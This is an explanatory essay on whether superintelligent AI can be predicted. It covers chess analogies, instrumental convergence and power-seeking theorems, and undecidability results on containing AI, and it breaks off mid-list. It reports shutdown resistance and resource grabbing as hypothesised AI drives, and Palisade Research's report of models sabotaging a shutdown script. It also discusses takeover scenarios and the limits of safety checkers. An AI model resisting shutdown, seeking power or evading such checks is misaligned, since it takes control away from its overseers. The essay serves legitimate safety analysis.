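One reader of the entry asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle they could, given the unlimited time and paper that Deutsch's argument assumes, but Vinge's Principle is about people who don't have them. Someone who did finish the calculation could also play the move themselves, so anyone able to predict Deep Blue's moves would still be able to play as well as it does.

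Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, because they had written it to look for positions it scored as good for its own side. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between predicting moves and predicting a result by imagining a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men apart by their moves. To guess what either will play, he can only pick the move that looks best to him. He would therefore guess the same move for both in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

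### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Even someone who knows nothing about chess strategy can be well calibrated about Deep Blue's moves. At the start of a game, Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and the forecaster can give each one a 5% chance. Deep Blue will play exactly one, so exactly one in twenty of these forecasts will come true.

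Arbital then introduces a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the forecaster's probabilities for Deep Blue's move in that position. The forecaster therefore has the same expectations about the next move whichever of the two is playing. But if the forecaster gives every legal move an equal chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them, and a child who has had a few lessons can beat it.

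Better forecasts make RandomBlue a better player, though still far worse than Deep Blue. Suppose a club player puts most of the probability on sensible moves but, each turn, puts 5% on moves that seem to give away a piece for nothing, because Deep Blue sometimes finds a sacrifice that people miss. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue then has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>) of giving away a piece at least once. Deep Blue makes such a move only when it has calculated that it will get something in return, but RandomBlue picks it at random and will usually just lose the piece.

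### Why a perfect calculator would expect the same result from both

The forecaster's beliefs contradict each other under the ordinary rules of probability. The probability of a whole game is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. So a forecaster who has a forecast for every position, and knows how they would reply, has fixed the probability of every possible game. Adding up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins gives its chance of winning. RandomBlue draws its moves from the same forecasts, so it has the same chance.

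Nobody can do that sum, because with about 30 legal moves a turn, there are roughly 10<sup>118</sup> ways to play 40 moves on each side. The forecaster can't work out what the move forecasts imply, and so predicts the result from other evidence, such as Deep Blue's record against strong players. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and a copy of the program would assign 100% probability to the move Deep Blue was going to play. RandomBlue, drawing its moves from that forecast, would then play exactly like Deep Blue. Philosophers call the ability to see every consequence of what one knows logical omniscience. People can reasonably expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue only because they lack this ability.

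Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in the entry *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program much stronger than Deep Blue. The rules of chess determine who can win from any position. No person or program, including Stockfish, has worked out all the consequences of those rules, but a stronger player has worked out more of them.

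This also explains why chess differs from pinball, an example that another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* raised. Nobody can predict the ball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A third reader answered that someone who knew the chance of each bounce could calculate that the ball would reach the bottom. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to win.

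### What a surprising move shows

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so a move with a 5% chance carries about 4.3. A forecaster who gives 20 moves 5% each knows in advance that the next move will carry 4.3 bits, whichever it is. If the forecaster instead gives one move 81% and the other nineteen 1% each, the expected surprise is about 1.5 bits, although any of the unlikely moves would carry 6.6. A forecaster can therefore expect a certain amount of surprise without having made a mistake. The expected surprise is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but the forecaster should draw opposite conclusions from a surprising move depending on which of them made it.

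Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. Suppose the forecaster thinks the obvious move gives Deep Blue a 60% chance of winning, three others give it 55%, 50% and 45%, and an odd-looking knight retreat gives it 20%. If Deep Blue retreats the knight, it must have rated the retreat above the other four moves. The forecaster may have overrated all four, but it is more likely that they greatly underrated the retreat.

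How much the estimate should rise depends on how reliable the player is. Suppose that of a million positions where Deep Blue could appear to give away its queen, the sacrifice works in 10,000. If Deep Blue plays it every time it works, and only once in 10,000 times when it doesn't, it will give up the queen 10,099 times and be right in 10,000 of them. The forecaster should therefore give the sacrifice a 1% chance of working before Deep Blue plays it and a 99% chance afterwards. When RandomBlue gives away its queen, the figure stays at 1%, because RandomBlue never checked whether the sacrifice works. Yudkowsky once called Deep Blue's kind of unpredictability creative and RandomBlue's noisy, in a line that Yampolskiy (2019) uses as an epigraph in *Unpredictability of AI*.

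Arbital adds that when Deep Blue makes a surprising move, its opponent should expect the rest of the game to go worse than they had thought. This can be true only if unsurprising moves make the opponent slightly more hopeful. If every possible move were bad news, the opponent should have lowered their hopes before the move.

The inference also fails if the player didn't really choose the move. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made an apparently pointless rook move shortly before it lost. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov concluded that the machine had seen very far ahead, but Murray Campbell, one of its designers, said a bug had made it pick a move at random.

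### Putting numbers on the result

Chess players use the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to estimate results from the difference between two players' ratings. The weaker player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

where *D* is how many points lower that player's rating is. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| Rating gap (*D*) | Expected score per game | Expected points in 100 games |
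|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1 |

For a gap of 800 points, 10<sup>800/400</sup> is 100, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01 points a game. That could mean one win or two draws in a hundred games, with the rest lost. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at about 3700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. The gap is 818 points, so a human playing at that peak rating could expect slightly less than one point in a hundred games.

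The formula uses ratings calculated from past results and no information about moves, so someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can use it as well as a grandmaster can. Its forecasts of who will win are also more certain for a long match than for a single game. A player rated 200 points below their opponent has a fair chance of winning one game, but if the games are independent, the chance of scoring at least 50 points out of 100 is less than one in a million. Watching a hundred games wouldn't make the stronger player's next move nearly as predictable as the result of the match.

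The formula becomes unreliable at very large rating gaps. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used it to calculate a 1 in 500 chance of beating a chess master and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. But titotal added that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk. When the weaker player can almost never win by skill, most of their remaining chance comes from things outside the game, which a rating barely reflects.

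### When this kind of prediction works

The observer has to know the goal. A grandmaster playing his five-year-old niece may be trying to lose, and his skill then makes it more likely that he will. Another entry in the book's supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why skill alone doesn't reveal the goal. Two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict. Two minds that are very good at steering it may steer towards quite different places. (The book describes Stockfish as "wanting" to win, as Lawfare notes in a review, because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.)

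The observer also needs evidence that the agent is skilled in the relevant domain. The friend who drives to the airport without trouble at home might get lost in another city, and Stockfish can't play Go. The evidence can come from a different contest in the same domain. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. Nobody has tried this, but the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, which seems safe given how far ahead the best programs are.

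The game must leave room to play better than the observer can. Tic-tac-toe leaves no such room, because even a superintelligence playing within the rules can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

Finally, skill must be able to control the result. A superintelligence betting on fair coin tosses would win about half of them, like anyone else. A player can also start too far behind for skill to matter, as can happen in chess when the stronger player gives up pieces at the start. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* suggests that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence at the strategy game StarCraft if it started 30 seconds late. The 30-second figure is a guess, but some delay would surely be enough.

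Pinball is a harder case. *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, or about 3,000-fold after five hits. But good players still score more than bad ones. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that experts keep the ball in parts of the table where they can control it. So it may be possible to predict that an expert will beat a beginner without being able to predict the ball's path.

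### From chess to the world

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from chess to everything a superintelligence might do. They write that smarter AIs will be harder to predict move by move, but that it will be easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

Understanding AI's review of their book, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that chess is a poor model for the world. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Both sides also start with equal forces, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would start with far less than governments and large companies have. A reader of the review added that chess has a definite end and that it is relatively easy to tell who is ahead. Struggles for power in the world have no such clear end, and a government can look secure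 for decades and then fall in a week. Anyone forecasting that an AI will "win" therefore has to specify what would count as winning, and by when.

Other players make things harder still. The programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2023) points out in *There is no hard takeoff* that the rules of Go are fixed and don't include other computers, so a program can master the game by playing against itself. An AI acting in the world would have to model rival computers, which might be modelling it in return.

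Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that the relevant contest is between AIs with long-term plans and people with AI tools of their own. They also expect extra intelligence to help less with long-term strategy than with engineering, because the world is too chaotic for elaborate plans. As evidence they cite tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, lower than doctors, who had scored about 1.2 above. The research group AI Impacts replies that running a company may also take other qualities, such as charisma, and that intelligence can still give some advantage in a chaotic world. The Swedish figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, since they compare people who differ only slightly in ability.

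Yudkowsky and Soares give their best reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They admit that an AI would sometimes have to wait for results, however fast it thought. If a shopping trip takes two hours of riding a horse and one hour in the shop, a car ten times faster than the horse only cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, because the hour in the shop stays the same. But a clever planner can get more out of old data, find quicker tests or run many at once. It can also skip the test by making a plan that works whichever guess turns out to be right. Engineers did this with GPS satellites, building them to keep time with or without the correction that Einstein's theory requires.

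The Intrinsic Perspective asked how a machine that couldn't predict next week's weather could conquer the world. A reader replied that the machine could choose a plan that works in any weather. Similarly, a driver can reach the airport without knowing which traffic lights will be red. This is a good answer to the objection about unknown rules, since a planner can allow for things it can't predict. It is a weaker answer when the machine faces opponents, who, unlike the weather, can look for the weak point in a plan and change what they do to exploit it.

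When an AI faces opponents, predicting the result depends on how far ahead the AI is. In an exchange on *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, one participant said that anyone could predict the result of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the twenty-first-century United States, and that the British could be sure of losing without knowing what a missile was. Another replied that this assumes an AI can make 500 years of progress before people notice that it is out of control. The lack of fixed rules hardly matters with a lead that large, but it might matter a great deal with a lead of a few months. *Understanding AI* expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rivals catching up within months.

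The review also points out that a person can get about an even chance against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. This is the argument behind Vinge's Principle in reverse, since someone who can find out the stronger player's moves can play as well as that player. A slightly weaker adviser would also help. By the Elo formula, a person rated 800 points below the best program expects 0.01 points a game, but 0.36 if they follow the advice of a program rated only 100 points below the best. Outside chess, this would work only if the second-best AI were really trying to help them.

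No such ratings exist for the world as a whole. The odds in chess come from a very large number of games, but no superintelligence has yet competed with humanity. A large enough lead may well make the result predictable outside chess too, but nobody can say how large a lead would be equivalent to 800 rating points in chess.

Stockfish's programmers chose its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers can't reliably do this for a superintelligence, because training produces goals that nobody asked for. If they are right, we can infer from the chess argument that the machine will probably achieve its goal, but not what that goal will be. Their conclusion that humanity would lose needs a separate argument about what agents with very different goals would have in common.

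## What can be inferred when the goal is unknown

People can infer some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with explorers on a distant planet who find a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed here and there by superconducting cables that carry a high-voltage current. The explorers have no idea what the structure is for, but they would still conclude that somebody built it. Whether the builders were making cars or computers, they had to move materials and energy, and pipes and cables do that well.

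Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. If it is true, an observer who doesn't know a superintelligence's final goal or its next move may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals.

The explorers have the easier job, though, because they only have to recognise a finished machine as engineering. To predict the machine, they would have had to guess which technology the aliens would use, and Arbital admits that superconductors may not be the best way to carry energy. Guessing that the aliens would transport energy efficiently is safer but less specific, and guessing that they would gather resources of some kind is safer and less specific still.

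### Four intermediate goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first well-known list of such goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called them drives, meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

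Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind or wise. But he also argued that a machine that plans towards some future end will usually adopt several intermediate goals.

**Self-preservation.** A robot whose goal is to play chess cannot play once it is switched off. It can therefore have a reason to choose plans in which it stays on, even if it does not fear death or value its own existence. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular machine, as long as another copy keeps pursuing the goal.

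An agent usually has a reason to keep its goals intact. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who tries to make it want to burn them. The agent can foresee that its altered self would burn them, so it has a reason to resist the change. Sometimes an agent has a reason to change its goals instead. For example, it might deliberately come to value revenge, and let others see this, so that they leave it alone.

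**Better thinking.** If an agent gets better at learning or calculating, it does better at everything afterwards. But improvement takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need to be clever itself. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

**Resources.** Almost every project takes matter, energy, space and time, and even a modest goal can create an endless demand for them. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always use more resources to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if no other action serves its goal better. It will stop sooner if resources are hard to get or if rivals already hold them.

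Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid getting into trouble, not because they feel an urge to. Similarly, the chess robot would gather resources only because it had worked out that they would help, so it must be capable of that reasoning. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a program would resist being switched off if it could plan across many kinds of activity and knew that it ran on a computer with an off switch. Deep Blue planned very well, but its plans contained only chess moves, so it never planned to protect its power supply.

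### Counting reward functions

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the claim for simple artificial worlds. In a slightly simplified form of their main example, an agent at a junction can enter the room on the right, enter the room on the left, or shut down for good. It can't leave a room once inside. The right room has two places where it can stay for ever, and the left room has one.

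A reward function gives each place a number. The agent tries to maximize its average reward over unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. With the two rooms and shutdown, there are four such places. If their rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them.

| First choice | Places to stay for good | Assignments that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 2 | 12 of 24 |
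| Go left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Shut down | 1 | 6 of 24 |

The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases. This is because shutdown is only one of four places and has the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, not because the agent has any special aversion to it.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment where shutdown has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of one place on the right makes going right best. Each assignment that favours shutdown yields a different one that favours going right, so at least as many assignments favour going right as favour shutdown, whatever the sizes of the rewards.

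The effect grows with the number of places. If there were a million other places to stay, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in 1,000,001. The earlier paper had proved that at least half of assignments favour avoiding shutdown in the original example. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. It also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

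Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state *s*, it is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average is over the possible reward functions. *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which it can't affect. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it has to accept whatever reward shutdown carries. An agent that can choose between the two places on the right has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

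These results depend on the assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which state it is in, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely follow the best possible policy in complicated environments. They expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. They also conjectured that agents that care enough about the future would gather resources at the expense of others. They proved neither claim.

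The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the two rooms still have three places between them, Dreamland is best in 97% of assignments. So either engineers could make an agent safe by adding enough harmless states, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

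### Useful for most goals, pursued by real systems

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split Omohundro's prediction about AI drives into a weak claim, that an AI *could* develop them, and a strong claim, that it very likely *would*. They thought the weak claim nearly certain. The strong claim needs more assumptions, and they tested it against human behavior. More money and clearer thinking would help most people get what they want, yet many turn down high-powered careers and some deliberately avoid becoming more rational. Anyone who defends the strong claim has to explain why machines would be different, or why these people would change if they became superintelligent.

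People are a good counterexample to a claim about every intelligent agent, but they are weaker evidence about a machine with one simple goal, because they care about many things at once, get tired and worry about what others think of them. Armstrong and his co-authors still considered Omohundro's agent a useful simplification, like supply and demand curves. They suggested that designers explain how their system would differ from it.

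Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's definition, which moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish a third, even stronger claim, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

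He also objects to assuming that rearranged rewards could easily have occurred. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers is mathematically possible, but that doesn't make it luck that he isn't a robber. Similarly, AI systems get their values from training, which doesn't shuffle them at random.

This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but it means that any forecast depends on how well training works. What most conceivable agents would do hardly matters if developers usually get roughly the values they intend, but it becomes relevant again if training often produces values nobody chose, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Thorstad leans towards the first view. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused. The refusal shows that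 the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but an answer in a conversation is limited evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Omohundro had predicted that AI systems would resist shutdown in order to finish a task. But researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models' behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority.

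Even an agent with a single goal won't necessarily take an action that serves that goal, because another action may serve it better. Arbital points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, trading with people would help a superintelligence obtain resources, but it might not trade if it could get more by taking what they have.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow worked out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. According to Thorstad, he found that they may tend to keep their options open, but not that they would protect those options no matter what they must give up. Getting rid of humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a convergence argument about people's ability to override an AI, rejects part of Gallow's criticism. But it concedes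 that we have only "an incentive, not a prediction" if we know which way an agent leans but not how strongly.

### When one option gives more power than another

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The paper considers an agent that chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own values, which are random and favour no outcome in advance. One position gives the agent more power than another if it can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. The agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the range of possible results in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a living agent can generally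 do nothing and get the same result as a dead one.

But most real choices involve giving something up, and then the question of which option gives more power may have no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

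An agent that is happy with any of the four outcomes except one will choose the veto, because it guarantees success, while the boost gives only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes will choose the boost, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent this is can't predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every possible situation by power can avoid this problem.

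The problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of almost complete control. Someone who can bring about nearly any outcome can satisfy nearly any goal, so Tarsney expects most such agents to be tempted by that control unless gaining it would require too great a sacrifice or they are already doing well. In a world of many strong agents, nobody can get close to complete control, and trying to is dangerous. We can then predict much less about what they will do from the convergence argument.

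### Selection among many agents

When there are many agents, another way to make predictions is to ask which kinds will become common, whatever each of them wants. Robin Hanson did this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), where he imagined colonists spreading through space. Some hurry on to the next star, while others stay to enjoy the place they have reached. Those who hurry get to new places first, so the frontier eventually consists mostly of their descendants. An observer can predict this without knowing why any of them hurried.

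In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied similar reasoning to an economy of human minds copied onto computers. If employers can copy a good worker cheaply, competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Most workers will then be copies of a small number of very productive people.

Omohundro also thought that competition would make agents more consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle, and a rival can make money by selling it tickets. Armstrong and his co-authors replied that people aren't fully consistent either, yet they seldom lose much this way. They accepted that the pressure to be consistent is greatest where competition is fierce, but noted that a group might agree to resist it to get along.

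For selection to work, agents must differ in ways that affect their success and pass those differences on to copies or successors. They must also compete for something scarce long enough for the less successful ones to die out or lose their share. A government or alliance strong enough to enforce rules can stop the process or change which agents do well. While people decide which AI systems to copy, for example, selection favours the ones that customers and developers like, which may not be the ones that seek the most power.

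A single superintelligence without rivals faces no such selection, so it could keep a very odd goal indefinitely. Hanson's reasoning is almost no help in predicting what such an agent would be like, whereas Tarsney's is most informative in this case. An observer would therefore need to know whether there will be one dominant agent or many before choosing which argument to rely on.

### Tendencies without methods or dates

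Arbital imagines the world as a very complicated game in which a superintelligence must first choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. People can be fairly confident that it will keep the first option open, but they can't say whether it will then buy shares, mine asteroids or use undiscovered physics. Bostrom likewise thought that people could predict that a superintelligence would pursue these intermediate goals, but not which actions it would take. The arguments also can't be used to predict when a superintelligence will be built, because they apply equally to one built next year and one built in a thousand years.

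Watching a superintelligence gather resources would not reveal much about its final goal. A machine with the goal of curing every disease and one with the goal of covering the planet in paperclips would both need electricity, and both might start by building power stations.

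## What mathematical proofs say about predicting a smarter system

The power-seeking theorems concern what an agent would do. Other researchers have tried to prove that, whatever a smarter system's goal, nobody can predict what it will do or check in advance that it is safe. Most of the mathematics is sound, and some of it is ninety years old. How much it implies about a superintelligence depends on the premises, which are often stronger than the papers' titles suggest.

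### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy gives the shortest of these proofs in *Unpredictability of AI*. He sets out to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter system will take, even if they know its goal.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
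4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This extends Vinge's Principle from chess to all decisions, which makes the third step harder to defend. In chess only the moves count, so anyone who matches Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue. But someone with a copy of a superintelligence could run it and read off each decision without becoming any smarter. The proof therefore has to be limited to people who predict without such help, and in time for the prediction to be useful.

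The proof also concerns all the decisions taken together. A person who predicted 99 decisions out of 100 but missed the brilliant one would still be less smart than the machine. The proof is therefore compatible with people predicting most of what a superintelligence does, presumably including that it will answer four when asked for two plus two.

Yampolskiy writes that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than random, and that they can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps. He cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to simple rules. For some of these, the only way to find the exact pattern after a million steps is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, ignored the detail inside each block, and found that they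 could often predict the large-scale pattern with a simpler rule.

The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move, but a chess website can guarantee that the move will be legal by checking it against the rules before accepting it. People can know a limit on everything a system does without knowing which permitted action it will take next. Whether anyone can prove such a limit for a powerful program is a separate question.

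### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on that program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever, so the checker would be wrong either way. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

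Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to harm. They imagined a checker that always correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Anyone who had it could also use it to find out whether some program *T* stops:

1. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
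2. *T* cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops, and otherwise does none.
3. Run the checker on HaltHarm. If it answers "harmful", *T* stops. If it answers "harmless", *T* runs for ever.

Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every *T* whether it halts, so none can decide for every program whether it will cause harm. For example, *T* might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. HaltHarm is then harmless only if no such number exists, as Goldbach conjectured in 1742. A perfect harm checker would settle every conjecture of this kind.

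Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that stops the machine whenever it is about to do harm and leaves it alone otherwise. They allow for approximate methods, which would at best have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts the theorem but points out that it only rules out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers need to know about the particular program they are working with. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is completely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every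 mathematical statement.

CSER also questions the assumption about running any program. As Turing noted, a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and nobody concludes from this ability that people are unpredictable in principle. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

The errors that Alfonseca and colleagues mention could also all be false alarms. Turing's theorem is about a checker that must answer every question correctly. A more cautious checker could approve a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless, and reject everything else. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its proofs were correct. For someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence, a false alarm is much less harmful than a false approval. But the checker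 might reject every program powerful enough to be worth running, and the theorem does not settle whether it would.

### What people can prove about single programs

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle called the busy beaver. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of instructions with a fixed number of states. In the version that counts steps, the busy beaver is the machine that runs longest before stopping, out of all machines with the same number of states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape. No program can calculate that longest running time for every number of states, because such a program would solve the halting problem. A machine still running after that time would never stop, so running it for that long would show whether it ever stops.

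When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, people believed that about 40 five-state machines ran for ever but had not proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled every case. An online group, most of whom held no academic post, worked through 181,385,789 machines and had a computer check the whole proof. Of the machines that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

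There was still no universal method. The group wrote a series of tests that each settled a large family of machines, and the last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it starts repeating.

The cases soon become much harder as the number of states grows. Whether some six-state machines ever stop seems to depend on difficult unsolved mathematics. One 744-state machine stops if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is false, and runs for ever if it is true, so proving that the machine never stops would prove the hypothesis. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they don't, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can use those axioms to prove that the machine never stops.

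Engineers regularly prove things about programs far bigger than these, so large programs aren't always hard to analyse. CSER argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. But people found the 13 awkward five-state machines by searching through all the possibilities, not by designing them. Developers of current AI systems also use a training process to search for numbers that give good results, rather than writing the important parts line by line, so there is no particular reason to expect the resulting system to be easy to prove things about.

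### Systems built for proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose designing AI systems so that their safety is easy to prove. Engineers would start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep the whole safe. One of the paper's examples resembles the chess website. A judge program checks each output before it leaves the system, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. Every output that leaves is therefore one the judge accepts, and people can be sure of this without understanding anything about the AI inside.

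The judge can't assess an answer that never arrives, so the AI must always stop, for example after a fixed number of steps. If it does, and its inputs have a fixed size, one could in principle test every input in advance instead of using the judge. But a 300-bit input, fewer than forty letters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore say only that stopping makes the question of safety decidable. Stopping doesn't guarantee that the AI is safe or that checking its safety is practical.

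Running a judge only on the outputs that actually occur takes much less work, but someone has to write the judge. This is easy for chess moves, but a judge for new factory designs must predict what would happen if people built the factory, which is the original problem. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that approving single outputs gives no guarantee about an agent that acts repeatedly. For example, a thousand messages could each look harmless and still add up to a harmful plan.

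### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

People sometimes know things about a system that the system itself can never tell them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties at once:

- **Accurate:** it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
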